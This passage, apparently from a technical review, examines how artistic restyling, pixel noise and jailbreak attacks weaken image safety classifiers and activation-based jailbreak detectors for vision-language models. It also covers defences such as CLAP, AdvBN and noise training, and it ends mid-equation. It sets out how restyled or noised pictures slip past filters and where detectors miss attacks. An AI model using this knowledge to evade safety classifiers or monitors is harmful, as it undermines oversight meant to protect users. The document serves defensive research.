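This is better evidence about style than the comparison between sources, because the subject of each picture stays the same. But the test is very small. If the 17 pictures were split about evenly between the two categories, each classifier was tested on only eight or nine at each strength, and a single changed classification would move its rate by about 12 points. The classifiers had also classified all the originals correctly, so their rates could only stay the same or fall. Some of the originals may have been borderline cases that would have been misclassified after any redrawing. As with the relighting attack, there is no control for the effect of redrawing alone.

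### Why training on photographs can fail

A simplified classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it scores a picture as

score = 2a + 2b,

where a measures how much nudity the picture shows and b measures how much of it looks like photographed skin, both from 0 to 1. It flags any score above 3. In a training set of photographs, the two features nearly always appear together. An explicit photograph scores 4, a landscape scores 0, and the rule makes no mistakes. Nothing in training reveals that only a should matter.

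When an editor turns the photograph into a painting, a stays at 1 but b falls. At b = 0.7 the score is 3.4, and the classifier still flags the picture. At b = 0.4 the score is 2.8, and the picture passes as safe. A real classifier has hundreds of features instead of two, but it has the same problem because training on photographs doesn't teach it to ignore features that disappear in a painting. If most of the paintings in its training set are harmless, it may also learn to treat brushstrokes as a sign of safety.

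Qu and colleagues describe NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 as trained only on "real-world" images, meaning images not generated by AI. These images are not all photographs. According to their appendix, NudeNet's training data included drawings and hentai (sexually explicit anime). This may be why NudeNet's score fell by only about 5 points on generated pictures, half as much as the scores of NSFW_Detector and Stable Diffusion's filter.

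VLMs are trained on a much wider range of pictures, but style can affect them too. *SAVER* (2025) reports that VLMs more often describe objects that are not there when a photograph has been turned into a cartoon, painting or sketch. A VLM used as a classifier could therefore misclassify a painting because it misidentifies what the painting shows, even if it applies the policy correctly.

Generated pictures were also easier to attack with faint noise. Of the pictures that Stable Diffusion's filter had originally classified correctly, it still classified 60% of the real ones and 35% of the generated ones correctly after a one-step noise attack. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers tended to be less confident about generated pictures, so less noise was needed to change the classification. An attacker could therefore gain from combining an unusual style with noise, though the study did not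 test painted photographs this way.

### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues trained a new classifier, PerspectiveVision, by fine-tuning LLaVA on 80% of the labelled pictures in their dataset, about half of which were AI-generated. Each training example paired a picture with a list of forbidden categories. For some unsafe pictures, they listed only categories that the picture did not violate and made "safe" the correct answer. This was meant to teach the model to apply the policy it was given instead of memorising which pictures are unsafe.

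PerspectiveVision had an F1 of 0.844 on the remaining 20% of the pictures, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. The table shows their results on five external datasets.

| External dataset | PerspectiveVision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| SMID (moral and immoral scenes) | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| MultiHeaded's training pictures (AI-generated) | 0.675 | 0.577 |
| NudeNet's training pictures | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.948 | 0.924 |
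| Violent behaviour | 0.908 | 0.921 |

The paper gives averages of 0.836 and 0.830, although the simple averages of these figures are 0.815 and 0.789. Either way, the improvement is modest. The last three datasets appear to contain only unsafe pictures, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. On the other two, where false alarms lower the score, PerspectiveVision still made many mistakes.

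The gain of almost 10 points on MultiHeaded's pictures is the best sign that training on generated pictures helps with new ones. Fine-tuning also made LLaVA much more resistant to noise. But Qu and colleagues do not report running PerspectiveVision on the painted photographs, so it is unclear whether retraining fixed the weakness that partly motivated it.

### Is painted content still unsafe?

All these scores are based on the assumption that a painting of something unsafe is itself unsafe. Qu and colleagues call this an open question, but they labelled each picture by its content and intention, "regardless of the representation form". The examples attached to their category definitions, which a language model wrote, include animated nudity and disturbing art.

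In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) took the opposite view and counted all artistic nudity as safe. They tested NudeNet and two other classifiers on pornography, on 3,173 nudes from the online art collection WikiArt, and on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored. The table shows the percentage that each classifier flagged.

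| Classifier | Pornography | Censored contemporary art | WikiArt nudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 95.8 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 94.7 | 47.9 | 35.8 |
| Private Detector | 72.2 | 21.5 | 7.4 |

Whether a classifier's verdict on a painted nude counts as an error depends on the moderation policy. NudeNet flagged 8% of the WikiArt nudes, and Riccio and colleagues count those flags as errors. Under a policy that bans all nudity, the errors would instead be the 92% that NudeNet did not flag.

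Realistic pictures also seem more likely to be flagged. About two thirds of the censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, and all three classifiers flagged them more often than the WikiArt nudes. OpenNSFW2 flagged 51% of female nudes from before 1800 but 21% of those from after 2000, perhaps because older painters tended to show bodies more realistically. The works differ in content as well, so style may not be the only reason.

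A sensible policy might treat paintings like photographs for some harms but not others. A sexual painting of a real person can humiliate them much as a photograph would, while a painted nude of an imaginary person may harm nobody. A swastika in a propaganda poster promotes hatred in any medium, but one in a history painting may not. If the policy allows a painting, letting it through is correct, even if the classifier flagged the original photograph.

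People also disagree about which pictures are unsafe. Qu and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce. Their score was 0.47. Judging by the final shares of safe, unsafe and unusable pictures, chance agreement would be about 37%, so two annotators agreed on roughly two thirds of the pictures. Some of the disagreement must have been over which pictures were too blurred or unclear to use. Agreement was only slightly lower for generated pictures (0.46) than for real ones (0.49), so artistic style was probably not the main cause.

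Higher agreement is possible when annotators rate each harm separately. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026), eight annotators rated 1,500 generated pictures this way. Kappa was about 0.85 for sexual content and for violence, but only 0.61 for hate speech and 0.62 for stereotypes. All the annotators were Greek, and a more varied group might have disagreed more. Published labels can also be wrong. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent or disputed labels in several public benchmarks, and the maintainers of two of them have accepted corrections.

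### Classifiers that read the policy

One solution is to let each user of a classifier define what counts as unsafe. In *UnsafeBench*, GPT-4V performed better when given written definitions. Its F1 was 0.61 when the question included no definitions, 0.68 when it included the category definitions, and 0.71 when it also told the model to forget its own definition.

*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeVision, a VLM trained to apply whatever policy it receives. Each picture in its training data came with six questions. For one, the researchers removed the correct category from the policy, and the model had to decline to name that category.

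The policies used to test SafeVision treat art differently from *UnsafeBench*. One policy classes paintings, sculptures and artworks that show an exposed person as normal content, but has a separate unsafe category for sexually explicit cartoons. In a demonstration with a nude artwork, SafeVision followed both an instruction to treat nude art as adult content and the opposite instruction. GPT-4o did not follow both. The developers chose this single example, but it shows the ability a classifier would need to apply a policy on art.

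On *UnsafeBench*, SafeVision had an F1 of 0.727, compared with 0.605 for GPT-4o and 0.539 for Llama Guard 3. It scored 0.969 on VisionHarm-C, a newer test from its own developers. About three quarters of the pictures in VisionHarm-C are AI-generated, but the results do not separate artistic pictures from photographic ones. The closest thing to a style test, a red filter over the pictures in another of the developers' datasets, lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 90.6%, but a colour tint is a much smaller change than turning a photograph into a painting.

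*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a label can depend on the policy. The researchers labelled the same 62 pairs of pictures under five policies, and the share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive to 59% under the strictest. They also report *UnsafeBench* scores, out of 100, of 22.7 for Llama Guard, 47.3 for Google's ShieldGemma 2 and 72.2 for their own policy-reading model. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma 2 were built around their own lists of harms, so part of the gap may come from applying a different policy rather than from failing to recognise what the pictures show.

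### Recent tests on generated pictures

None of these tests from 2025 and 2026 isolates artistic style. Giakoumoglou and colleagues come closest to current practice because they tested moderation services that companies use. The table gives precision and recall in per cent, with even mildly harmful pictures counted as unsafe.

| System | Sexual, precision | Sexual, recall | Violent, precision | Violent, recall |
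|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 98.2 | 30.4 | 93.4 | 68.6 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 64.7 | 70.7 | 93.7 | 63.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 10.0 | 20.1 | 59.3 | 37.2 |

OpenAI's service missed most of the sexual pictures mainly because of where the study set the threshold for flagging, rather than because it could not recognise the content. Its scores ranked unsafe pictures above safe ones 92% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more but also raised more false alarms.

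Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the systems perform poorly because they were trained mostly on real pictures. They did not test this with matching photographs, but their annotators rated how easily each picture could pass for a photograph. They do not report a comparison of recall between the most and least realistic pictures, which would give a first estimate of how much style matters.

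## Detectors tested on attacks they were not trained on

An image safety classifier classifies a picture from outside the model it protects. Another kind of detector monitors the VLM's activations while the VLM processes an input. Running one requires access to the model's internals, which only the provider has for a commercial model.

*From "Sure" to "Sorry"* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises many existing detectors for recognising only specific types of attack or being too slow for practical use. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve both problems with Learning to Detect (LoD), a detector trained without any attacks, using only harmless requests and undisguised harmful ones.

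### From activations to an alarm

LoD works as follows:

1. The VLM reads the picture and the text. At every layer, LoD records the activation at the last position of the input, which is a list of several thousand numbers.
2. A separate classifier for each layer turns that list into a probability that the input is unsafe.
3. LoD keeps the layers whose classifiers were at least 90% accurate on validation examples, and puts their probabilities in a list S.
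4. An autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, produces a reconstruction Ŝ of the list.
5. If S and Ŝ differ by more than a threshold, LoD flags the input as an attack.

The classifier at layer l computes

C_l(h) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activation and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. The weights w then point in a "safety direction". The further an activation lies along it, the more it resembles the activations of harmful requests.

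The autoencoder trains only on harmless inputs, so it learns how their scores usually vary from layer to layer and rebuilds other patterns badly. The anomaly score is

δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖².

Suppose LoD uses three layers. It might reconstruct a harmless input's scores of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20 as 0.10, 0.12 and 0.17, which gives δ of about 0.001. It might reconstruct an attack's scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives δ = 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.42.

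The layer classifiers were trained on only 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, with another 100 pairs for validation, and the autoencoder on 320 safe inputs, with 80 for validation. Training took 14 seconds. The harmless texts came from GQA, a collection of questions about pictures, and the harmful ones from AdvBench. An image generator produced a matching picture for each text, so the classifiers can't separate the two classes just by telling generated pictures from photographs.

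LoD can catch unfamiliar attacks because a disguised request still looks partly harmful inside the model. On average, attacked inputs had layer scores between those of harmless and plainly harmful inputs. Liang and colleagues argue that jailbreaks designed to change the model's final output leave traces in earlier layers.

### AUROC and the main results

The main measure of detection in this work is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of attacks detected against the share of harmless inputs flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

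AUROC = P(score of a random attack > score of a random harmless input),

with ties counting as half. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.3 and two harmless inputs score 0.4 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank attacks as safer than harmless inputs.

Liang and colleagues tested LoD on three open VLMs with six kinds of attack and compared it with five other detectors. MirrorCheck, CIDER and JailGuard use only the VLM's inputs and outputs, while GradSafe uses gradients and HiddenDetect uses activations. The table shows the average AUROC over the six attacks and the range of running times across the three models.

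| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | CogVLM | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.596 | 2.0–3.1 |
| CIDER | 0.443 | 0.567 | 0.485 | 0.8–1.4 |
| JailGuard | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.592 | 15.2–21.2 |
| GradSafe | 0.635 | 0.941 | 0.644 | 0.9–1.1 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.823 | 0.775 | 0.829 | 0.4–0.9 |
| LoD | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.3–0.6 |

LoD had the best average on all three models and was the fastest detector. Its lead was largest on the attacks that other detectors handled worst. On LLaVA, for example, GradSafe's AUROC was 0.99 for one attack and 0.03 for another, while LoD's never fell below 0.96. LoD's averages barely changed in a larger test with more than 1,600 samples of most attacks.

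Both stages of LoD matter. In any one layer, the scores of attacks and harmless inputs overlap considerably. When Liang and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a separate threshold for each layer, the average AUROC fell to between 0.86 and 0.88.

*HiddenDetect* (2025), which measures how strongly activations point towards a refusal, also found differences between layers. In LLaVA-1.6, harmful and harmless inputs were mixed in the early layers and furthest apart in layers 22 to 24. In the final layer, many harmful inputs still had lower refusal scores than harmless ones.

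### No attack that changes only style

The next table shows what each attack changes and LoD's results on LLaVA. The last column gives the share of attacks detected at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs.

| Attack | What it changes | AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | Presents the request as a flowchart | 0.990 | 48% |
| JOOD | Transforms the input into an unfamiliar form | 0.967 | 44% |
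| HADES | Constructs a picture and adds a perturbation | 0.999 | 98% |
| MML | Hides the request across picture and text | 0.965 | 0% |
| VAJM | Adds tuned noise to the picture | 0.996 | 80% |
| UMK | Adds tuned noise and tuned text | 0.976 | 22% |

The test therefore covers pixel noise, hidden or recombined content, and inputs unlike those in ordinary training data. As far as the papers show, none of the attacks changes only the medium, colour or lighting while keeping the objects and words fixed. JOOD may come closest, but its unfamiliar inputs do not necessarily show the same content in a new style.

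These results give some reason to expect that LoD would catch a style-based jailbreak. If the VLM still understands the harmful request, its middle layers may still represent the harm. But the new style might weaken the internal safety signal that LoD relies on, as adding an image did in Zou and colleagues' tests. Without a test on the same harmful content in several styles, we can't tell which effect would be larger.

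### A high AUROC with few detections

AUROC can be misleading, as LoD's result on MML shows. Its AUROC was 96.5%, meaning that an MML attack scored higher than a harmless input in that share of pairs. But with false alarms limited to 1%, LoD detected none of these attacks on any of the three models, because the few harmless inputs with the highest scores set the threshold and all the MML attacks scored below it. Averaged over the six attacks, LoD detected 49% on LLaVA, 76% on Qwen2.5-VL and 72% on CogVLM at the same limit. These rates are imprecise because there were at most a few hundred harmless inputs, so the threshold depends on a handful of scores.

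The choice of harmless inputs strongly affects detection results. An earlier version of *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) mainly used harmless questions from the SEED-Bench benchmark. In that version, LoD had an average AUROC of 0.9999 and detected every MML attack at a 1% false-alarm rate. The current version uses MM-Vet2, whose questions require a wider mix of skills.

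The earlier version's scores for LLaVA explain the change. The MML attacks scored between 0.44 and 0.54. SEED-Bench inputs scored at most 0.24, so a threshold could separate them perfectly from the attacks. But MM-Vet2 inputs scored as high as 0.75, and one harmless request for Python code to reproduce a figure scored higher than an MML attack.

### When attacks are rare

In the main test, half the inputs were attacks. In ordinary use, attacks are probably much rarer, which changes what an alarm means. If a share π of inputs are attacks, and the detector flags a share d of attacks and a share f of harmless inputs, then the share of alarms that are real is

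πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless inputs. About 2% of its 5,090 alarms are therefore real attacks.

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. For everyday use, Liang and colleagues suggest setting LoD's threshold at the 90th percentile of scores for about 100 harmless inputs, which flags about 10% of similar harmless inputs. If attacks were this rare, fewer than 1% of LoD's alarms would be real, even if it caught every attack.

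A detector this imprecise could still be useful if the inputs it flags only go through a slower second check. Blocking all of them would mostly affect innocent users.

Harmless pictures in unusual styles could produce many of the false alarms. Suppose 5% of harmless inputs contain sketches, filtered photos or cartoons, and a detector flags 40% of these but only 1% of the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate would be

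0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 2.95%,

and about two thirds of the false alarms would fall on that 5%. A test with only ordinary photographs would report a rate of 1%. The harmless examples used to set the threshold and to test the detector therefore need to include sketches, filtered photos and cartoons.

Liang and colleagues scored harmless exam questions on art, computer science and mathematics. On LLaVA, the average anomaly score was 0.03 for art, 0.10 for computer science and 0.11 for mathematics, compared with 0.10 for MM-Vet2 and 0.48 to 0.90 for the attacks. The low score for art is encouraging, since the questions probably include some paintings. But the average does not show how many individual questions scored high enough to cause false alarms.

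### Unusual is not the same as harmful

An autoencoder trained only on harmless inputs cannot directly distinguish a new attack from a new kind of harmless input. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such "one-class" detectors tend to confuse the two and reject too many harmless inputs. The paper's alternative compares an input with both harmless and harmful examples. A strange but harmless cartoon might be far from both groups, so its distance from the harmless examples would not be enough to classify it as an attack.

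Detectors that compare with both groups can still raise many false alarms. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested one of Hua and colleagues' detectors alongside their own, *SALLIE*, which looks up the most similar stored examples at each layer. They set the thresholds to allow at most 0.1% false alarms on validation data. On new harmless images, Hua and colleagues' detector had average false-alarm rates of 34% with Gemma 3 and 9% with Phi-3.5. SALLIE's rates were 0% and 11%, respectively.

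SALLIE's test also included 140 pictures of written instructions meant to hijack an AI agent, in eight colour schemes. SALLIE caught all of them with Phi-3.5 and none with Gemma 3. This is a little closer to a test of style, but Azov and colleagues do not separate the colour schemes in their main results, and a written instruction on a coloured background is very different from a restyled photograph. They leave robustness to different visual renderings to future work.

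For text-only models, a detection threshold set on one group of prompts can transfer badly to another. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless instructions. On real users' prompts, one detector's false-alarm rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detector then caught fewer attacks. For one attack on Llama 3, it had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 0.2% of cases. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the detectors that use a model's internals, including GradSafe and an adapted HiddenDetect, caught more than 42% of attacks on average over 12 attack types.

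Adding examples to a detector's reference data to catch one attack can weaken its detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples resembling the missed attack, detection of that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 types fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same kind of change cut detection of the other types from 47% to about 10% and did not improve detection of the targeted attack. A developer who adds stylised pictures to a detector's data would need to retest it on all the other attacks.

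### What the safety signal responds to

A classifier may separate safe from unsafe examples using a cue that is only correlated with harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on the activations of text models. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on data similar to their training data. But when the harmful parts of requests were replaced with harmless ones and the sentence structure was kept, the classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of the requests. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Rewording the harmless requests to change their structure removed most of the false alarms.

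LoD's layer classifiers could have a similar weakness. Their harmless training examples are questions about a scene, while the harmful ones are mostly instructions, so the classifiers could be separating them partly by the form of the text. Replacing AdvBench with another set of harmful requests hardly changed LoD's results, but both sets may share this cue. A fairer training set would pair each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same form and use the same range of picture styles for both.

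Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, make a broader criticism. They argue that accurate classification shows neither what a safety signal depends on nor whether developers can use it to control the model. They propose measuring four things separately:

- whether a classifier can read the signal from the model's activations;
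- whether the signal depends on the combination of picture and text, rather than on one of them;
- whether editing the signal changes the model's assessment or behaviour;
- whether the same edit leaves harmless inputs alone.

They tested LlavaGuard, a VLM built as a safety classifier, and Qwen3.5-9B, a general VLM, on harm that arises from a picture and text together. To isolate the effect of the combination, they computed

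r = h(both) − h(picture) − h(text) + μ,

where each h is the model's activation for that version of the input, and μ is the average activation for harmless pairs. If the picture and text each contributed separately, the subtraction would remove most of what they contribute alone.

A classifier using Qwen3.5's ordinary activations was 88% accurate on groups of examples held out from training. But it gave this kind of harm an average probability of 0.81 with the picture and 0.82 without it, so it was evidently relying on the text. On LlavaGuard, a classifier using r was 98% accurate, and the probability fell from 0.86 to 0.02 when the picture was missing, so its signal did depend on the combination of picture and text.

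Park and colleagues then suppressed parts of each model's harm signal. On LlavaGuard, suppressing four to eight features removed the signal and left harmless inputs almost unaffected, but suppressing only one, or many more, disrupted harmless inputs too. On Qwen3.5, they found no setting that removed the signal without side effects. Even on LlavaGuard, the effect on answers was modest. A related edit lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one judging model, and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another.

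The two models differ in purpose and training, and the results depend on the layer and editing method, so they do not show that one type of VLM is generally easier to control. Detection can also be useful without control, because a provider can block a flagged input. For style changes, it matters more what the signal depends on. A detector that relies mainly on the text might be unaffected when a photograph becomes a watercolour, but it could also miss harm that appears only in the picture.

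## Training and preprocessing meant to remove style

Developers can make style matter less by training the model to ignore it or by changing the input before the model processes it. Detectors, by contrast, leave the model unchanged and look for signs of an attack. Visual normalisation and retraining safety classifiers on generated images are modest ways to reduce the effect of style. More ambitious methods separate style from content inside the model or replace the image with text.

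### Learning about pictures from captions

According to a theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues, a network can isolate content only if every style variable changes during training. This is hard to achieve with images. Cropping a photograph of a dog or shifting its colours is easy, but turning it into a sketch without altering the dog is difficult. In a caption, the same change only requires replacing the word "photograph" with "sketch".

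Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *CLAP*, used this idea to refine CLIP's shared space for pictures and captions. If a network learns to ignore style words in captions, they reasoned, it should also ignore the matching styles in pictures. Their method, Contrastive Learning with Augmented Prompts (CLAP), works as follows:

1. A template produces 480 captions for each class by combining 10 colours, 3 sizes, 8 types of image and 2 art styles. One example is "a realistic painting of a large red car".
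2. The method makes an altered copy of each caption by deleting some of the style words or changing the word order. The class name, "car", always stays.
3. CLIP's text encoder, which stays frozen, turns both versions into embeddings.
4. A small network placed after the encoder learns to give the two versions similar embeddings.
5. After training, the same small network refines the embeddings from both of CLIP's encoders, although it has never trained on a picture.

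The training objective is a contrastive loss called InfoNCE:

L = −(1/b) Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(tᵢ, t̃ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(tᵢ, t̃ⱼ)/τ) ].

Here b is the number of captions in a batch, tᵢ is a caption, t̃ᵢ is its altered copy, and sim is the similarity of their refined embeddings. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity count.

Suppose a batch contains one caption about a car and one about a dog, and τ is 0.1. If the car caption has a similarity of 0.9 to its own copy and 0.5 to the dog's copy, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss for that caption is about 0.02. If deleting the word "painting" from the car's copy lowers the first similarity to 0.6, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. Training to lower the loss therefore reduces the influence of the deleted words. The denominator keeps different captions apart, much like the entropy term in the theory. CLAP also adds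 a second, weighted loss of the same form that compares each altered caption with the bare class name.

In CLAP, an object's size and colour count as style, because the method deletes the words for them. Lighting is not in the template, so the training does not cover it.

### How much CLAP improves CLIP

In zero-shot classification, CLIP labels a picture without labelled examples by choosing the class whose text is closest to it. Cai and colleagues tested zero-shot classification on four datasets. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet include several media, such as photographs and paintings, while VLCS combines four datasets of photographs. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The middle column is for the same small network trained on generated pictures with random crops and colour distortion.

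| Text for each class | CLIP | Trained on altered pictures | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 77.4 | 76.1 | 79.9 |
| "a [class] in a photo" | 78.4 | 76.4 | 79.8 |
| "a photo of a [class]" | 79.7 | 77.4 | 80.6 |
| Class name with random noise | 70.4 | 69.9 | 76.1 |

CLAP was more accurate than CLIP with every prompt wording on every dataset. The version trained on images did worse than CLIP on average, and on DomainNet its accuracy with the class name alone was 51.5%, compared with CLIP's 57.8%. This supports the claim that varying style through captions works better than varying it through crops and colour shifts.

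But CLAP's advantage was only 0.9 points with the prompt wording that suited CLIP best. A good part of the benefit seems to come from lower sensitivity to prompt wording, which has little to do with image style. With the class name alone as the prompt, the largest gain was on VLCS, from 76.4% to 82.6%, even though VLCS contains only photographs. With "a photo of a [class]", the gain on VLCS shrank to one point.

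CLAP helped more when a simple classifier was trained on one labelled picture per class. Accuracy rose by about 10 points on PACS, 3.5 on VLCS, 2.5 on OfficeHome and 1.5 on DomainNet.

Cai and colleagues also attacked the classifiers with faint pixel noise. The next table gives the percentage of pictures each classifier still labelled correctly, averaged over the four collections. FGSM computes the noise in one step, while PGD and CW refine it repeatedly.

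| Attack | CLIP, zero-shot | CLAP, zero-shot | CLIP, one example | CLAP, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.5 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 50.7 |
| PGD | 13.0 | 14.0 | 16.9 | 28.6 |
| CW | 11.0 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 9.2 |

In the zero-shot tests, CLAP led by 2.5 points without an attack and by 2.3 under FGSM, so it was slightly better at recognition in general but no more resistant to FGSM noise. Under PGD, average accuracy rose from 16.9% to 28.6%, mostly because of PACS, where it rose from 34.8% to 73.4%. The average on the other three datasets rose from 11.0% to 13.7%. Both versions still failed on most images under the stronger attacks.

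CLAP would not work directly with most VLMs that answer in text, because it refines one embedding for the whole image, whereas those models usually pass the language model an embedding for each patch. Better recognition also would not close a comprehension–safety gap.

### Training against the worst-case style

An older method, Adversarial Batch Normalization (AdvBN), uses the other definition of style, the mean and spread of each feature channel. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, which trains image classifiers on values of these statistics chosen to worsen the classifiers' predictions.

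AdvBN splits an already trained classifier in two. The early layers turn a batch of pictures into activations f, with a mean μ in each channel. The method then changes the activations to

f′ = δ_σ · (f − μ) + δ_μ · μ,

where δ_σ stretches or shrinks the channel's spread and δ_μ raises or lowers its mean. Both multipliers must stay within a fixed distance of 1. In a few gradient steps, the method finds the multipliers that most increase the classifier's error. It then updates the later layers so that they make fewer errors on both the altered and the original activations, and moves on to the next batch.

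This rescaling is almost the same as in the feature-space attack of Xu and colleagues, but AdvBN uses it for training. AdvBN calculates the statistics over a whole batch and needs no paintings or sketches. To see what the changes looked like, Shu and colleagues turned some altered activations back into pictures. Colours became dull or unnatural, a dog's fur became smooth, and a zebra lost its stripes.

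The table shows accuracy in per cent for versions of ResNet-50. The stylised pictures are the repainted ImageNet photographs of Geirhos and colleagues.

| Training | Stylised pictures | Sketches | Photographs with Instagram filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4 | 24.1 | 67.2 |
| Pixel noise | 9.1 | 25.3 | 68.2 |
| Photographs and stylised pictures | 10.4 | 26.9 | 68.5 |
| AdvBN | 11.9 | 27.9 | 69.5 |
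| AutoAugment | 8.2 | 26.7 | 70.1 |
| AutoAugment and AdvBN | 14.1 | 30.3 | 71.1 |

AdvBN did better than training on pixel noise, as expected if style and noise are different problems. Adding it to AutoAugment, a set of ordinary image changes chosen by an automated search, also gave better results than AutoAugment alone. Still, the best combination in the table misclassified 86% of the stylised pictures and 70% of the sketches.

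These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe a classifier trained only on ImageNet labels, and CLIP's encoder depends much less on texture. Vision transformers do not use batch normalisation, so a version of the method for current VLMs would need a different design. Training on the worst style within a limit could still be useful, though the feature-space attack usually succeeded even after Xu and colleagues had trained a classifier against it.

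### Pixel-noise training in 2026

Most work on hardening multimodal models still concerns faint noise. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared several approaches using LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. Their training follows the same pattern as AdvBN, with the damaging change in the pixels:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ].

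For each picture x and question p, an inner search finds the noise δ that most increases the model's loss L on the correct answer y. An outer step then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that loss.

The table shows results on ordinary pictures and under the study's strongest noise attack. Caption scores are CIDEr multiplied by 100, and answer scores are accuracy in per cent. FARE is an earlier method that trains CLIP's encoder against noise while keeping its embeddings close to the originals, so the encoder can be swapped into an existing VLM.

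| Vision encoder and training | Captions, ordinary | Captions, attacked | Answers, ordinary | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary CLIP, then noise training of the VLM | 54.8 | 0 | 36.6 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Encoder pretrained on noisy pictures and captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same encoder, then noise training of the VLM | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

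Noise training gave no protection to a VLM with an ordinary CLIP encoder and made it much worse on normal images. It helped only when the encoder had already learned to resist noise by training on a very large set of captioned images, and it worked best with that encoder frozen. When noise training also updated the encoder, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1.

An encoder trained to resist noise using only ImageNet labels scored only 7.3 on captioning and 10.1% on question answering under attack. Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images together with text matters, and that scale alone is not enough. They also report that their hardened models produced much less toxic text under jailbreaks that use tuned noise.

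Training an encoder to resist noise can make it lose some fine detail. On TextVQA, a set of questions about words in pictures, the model with an ordinary CLIP encoder scored 42.9% without an attack, while the FARE version scored 31.0%. The best encoder for noise training dropped less, from 39.0% before that training to 36.3% after it. A safety system also has to read words in pictures, so an encoder that resists noise but reads small letters less well may miss a written threat.

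Adding random noise to the input is a defence that needs less computation. It restored much of the ordinary model's performance under attack while barely affecting its answers to normal pictures. The similarity between the embeddings of attacked and original pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence worked even when the attacker anticipated random noise in general, but Malik and colleagues do not claim that it would withstand an attacker with complete knowledge of it.

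There is little reason to expect adding random noise to work against style changes. Random noise disrupts the precise pattern that tuned noise depends on, but a watercolour still looks like a watercolour when noise is added. Training on noise has a similar limit, because most style changes alter pixels by far more than the training allows for.

### Transcribing before judging

Turning a picture into words before the model judges it removes style much more thoroughly. The words of a sign are the same whether the sign is neat, blurred or painted. Models have also had more safety training on text than on pictures, so they may judge the text more accurately than the picture.

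Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, tested this on a comprehension–safety gap. They found that VLMs often followed harmful written requests in degraded images even though they could still read most of the words. Their defence is an instruction with three steps. The model transcribes the text in the picture, decides whether the transcription is harmful, and only then answers or refuses. They write the process as

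P(T, S, R | I) = P(T | I) · P(S | T) · P(R | S, T),

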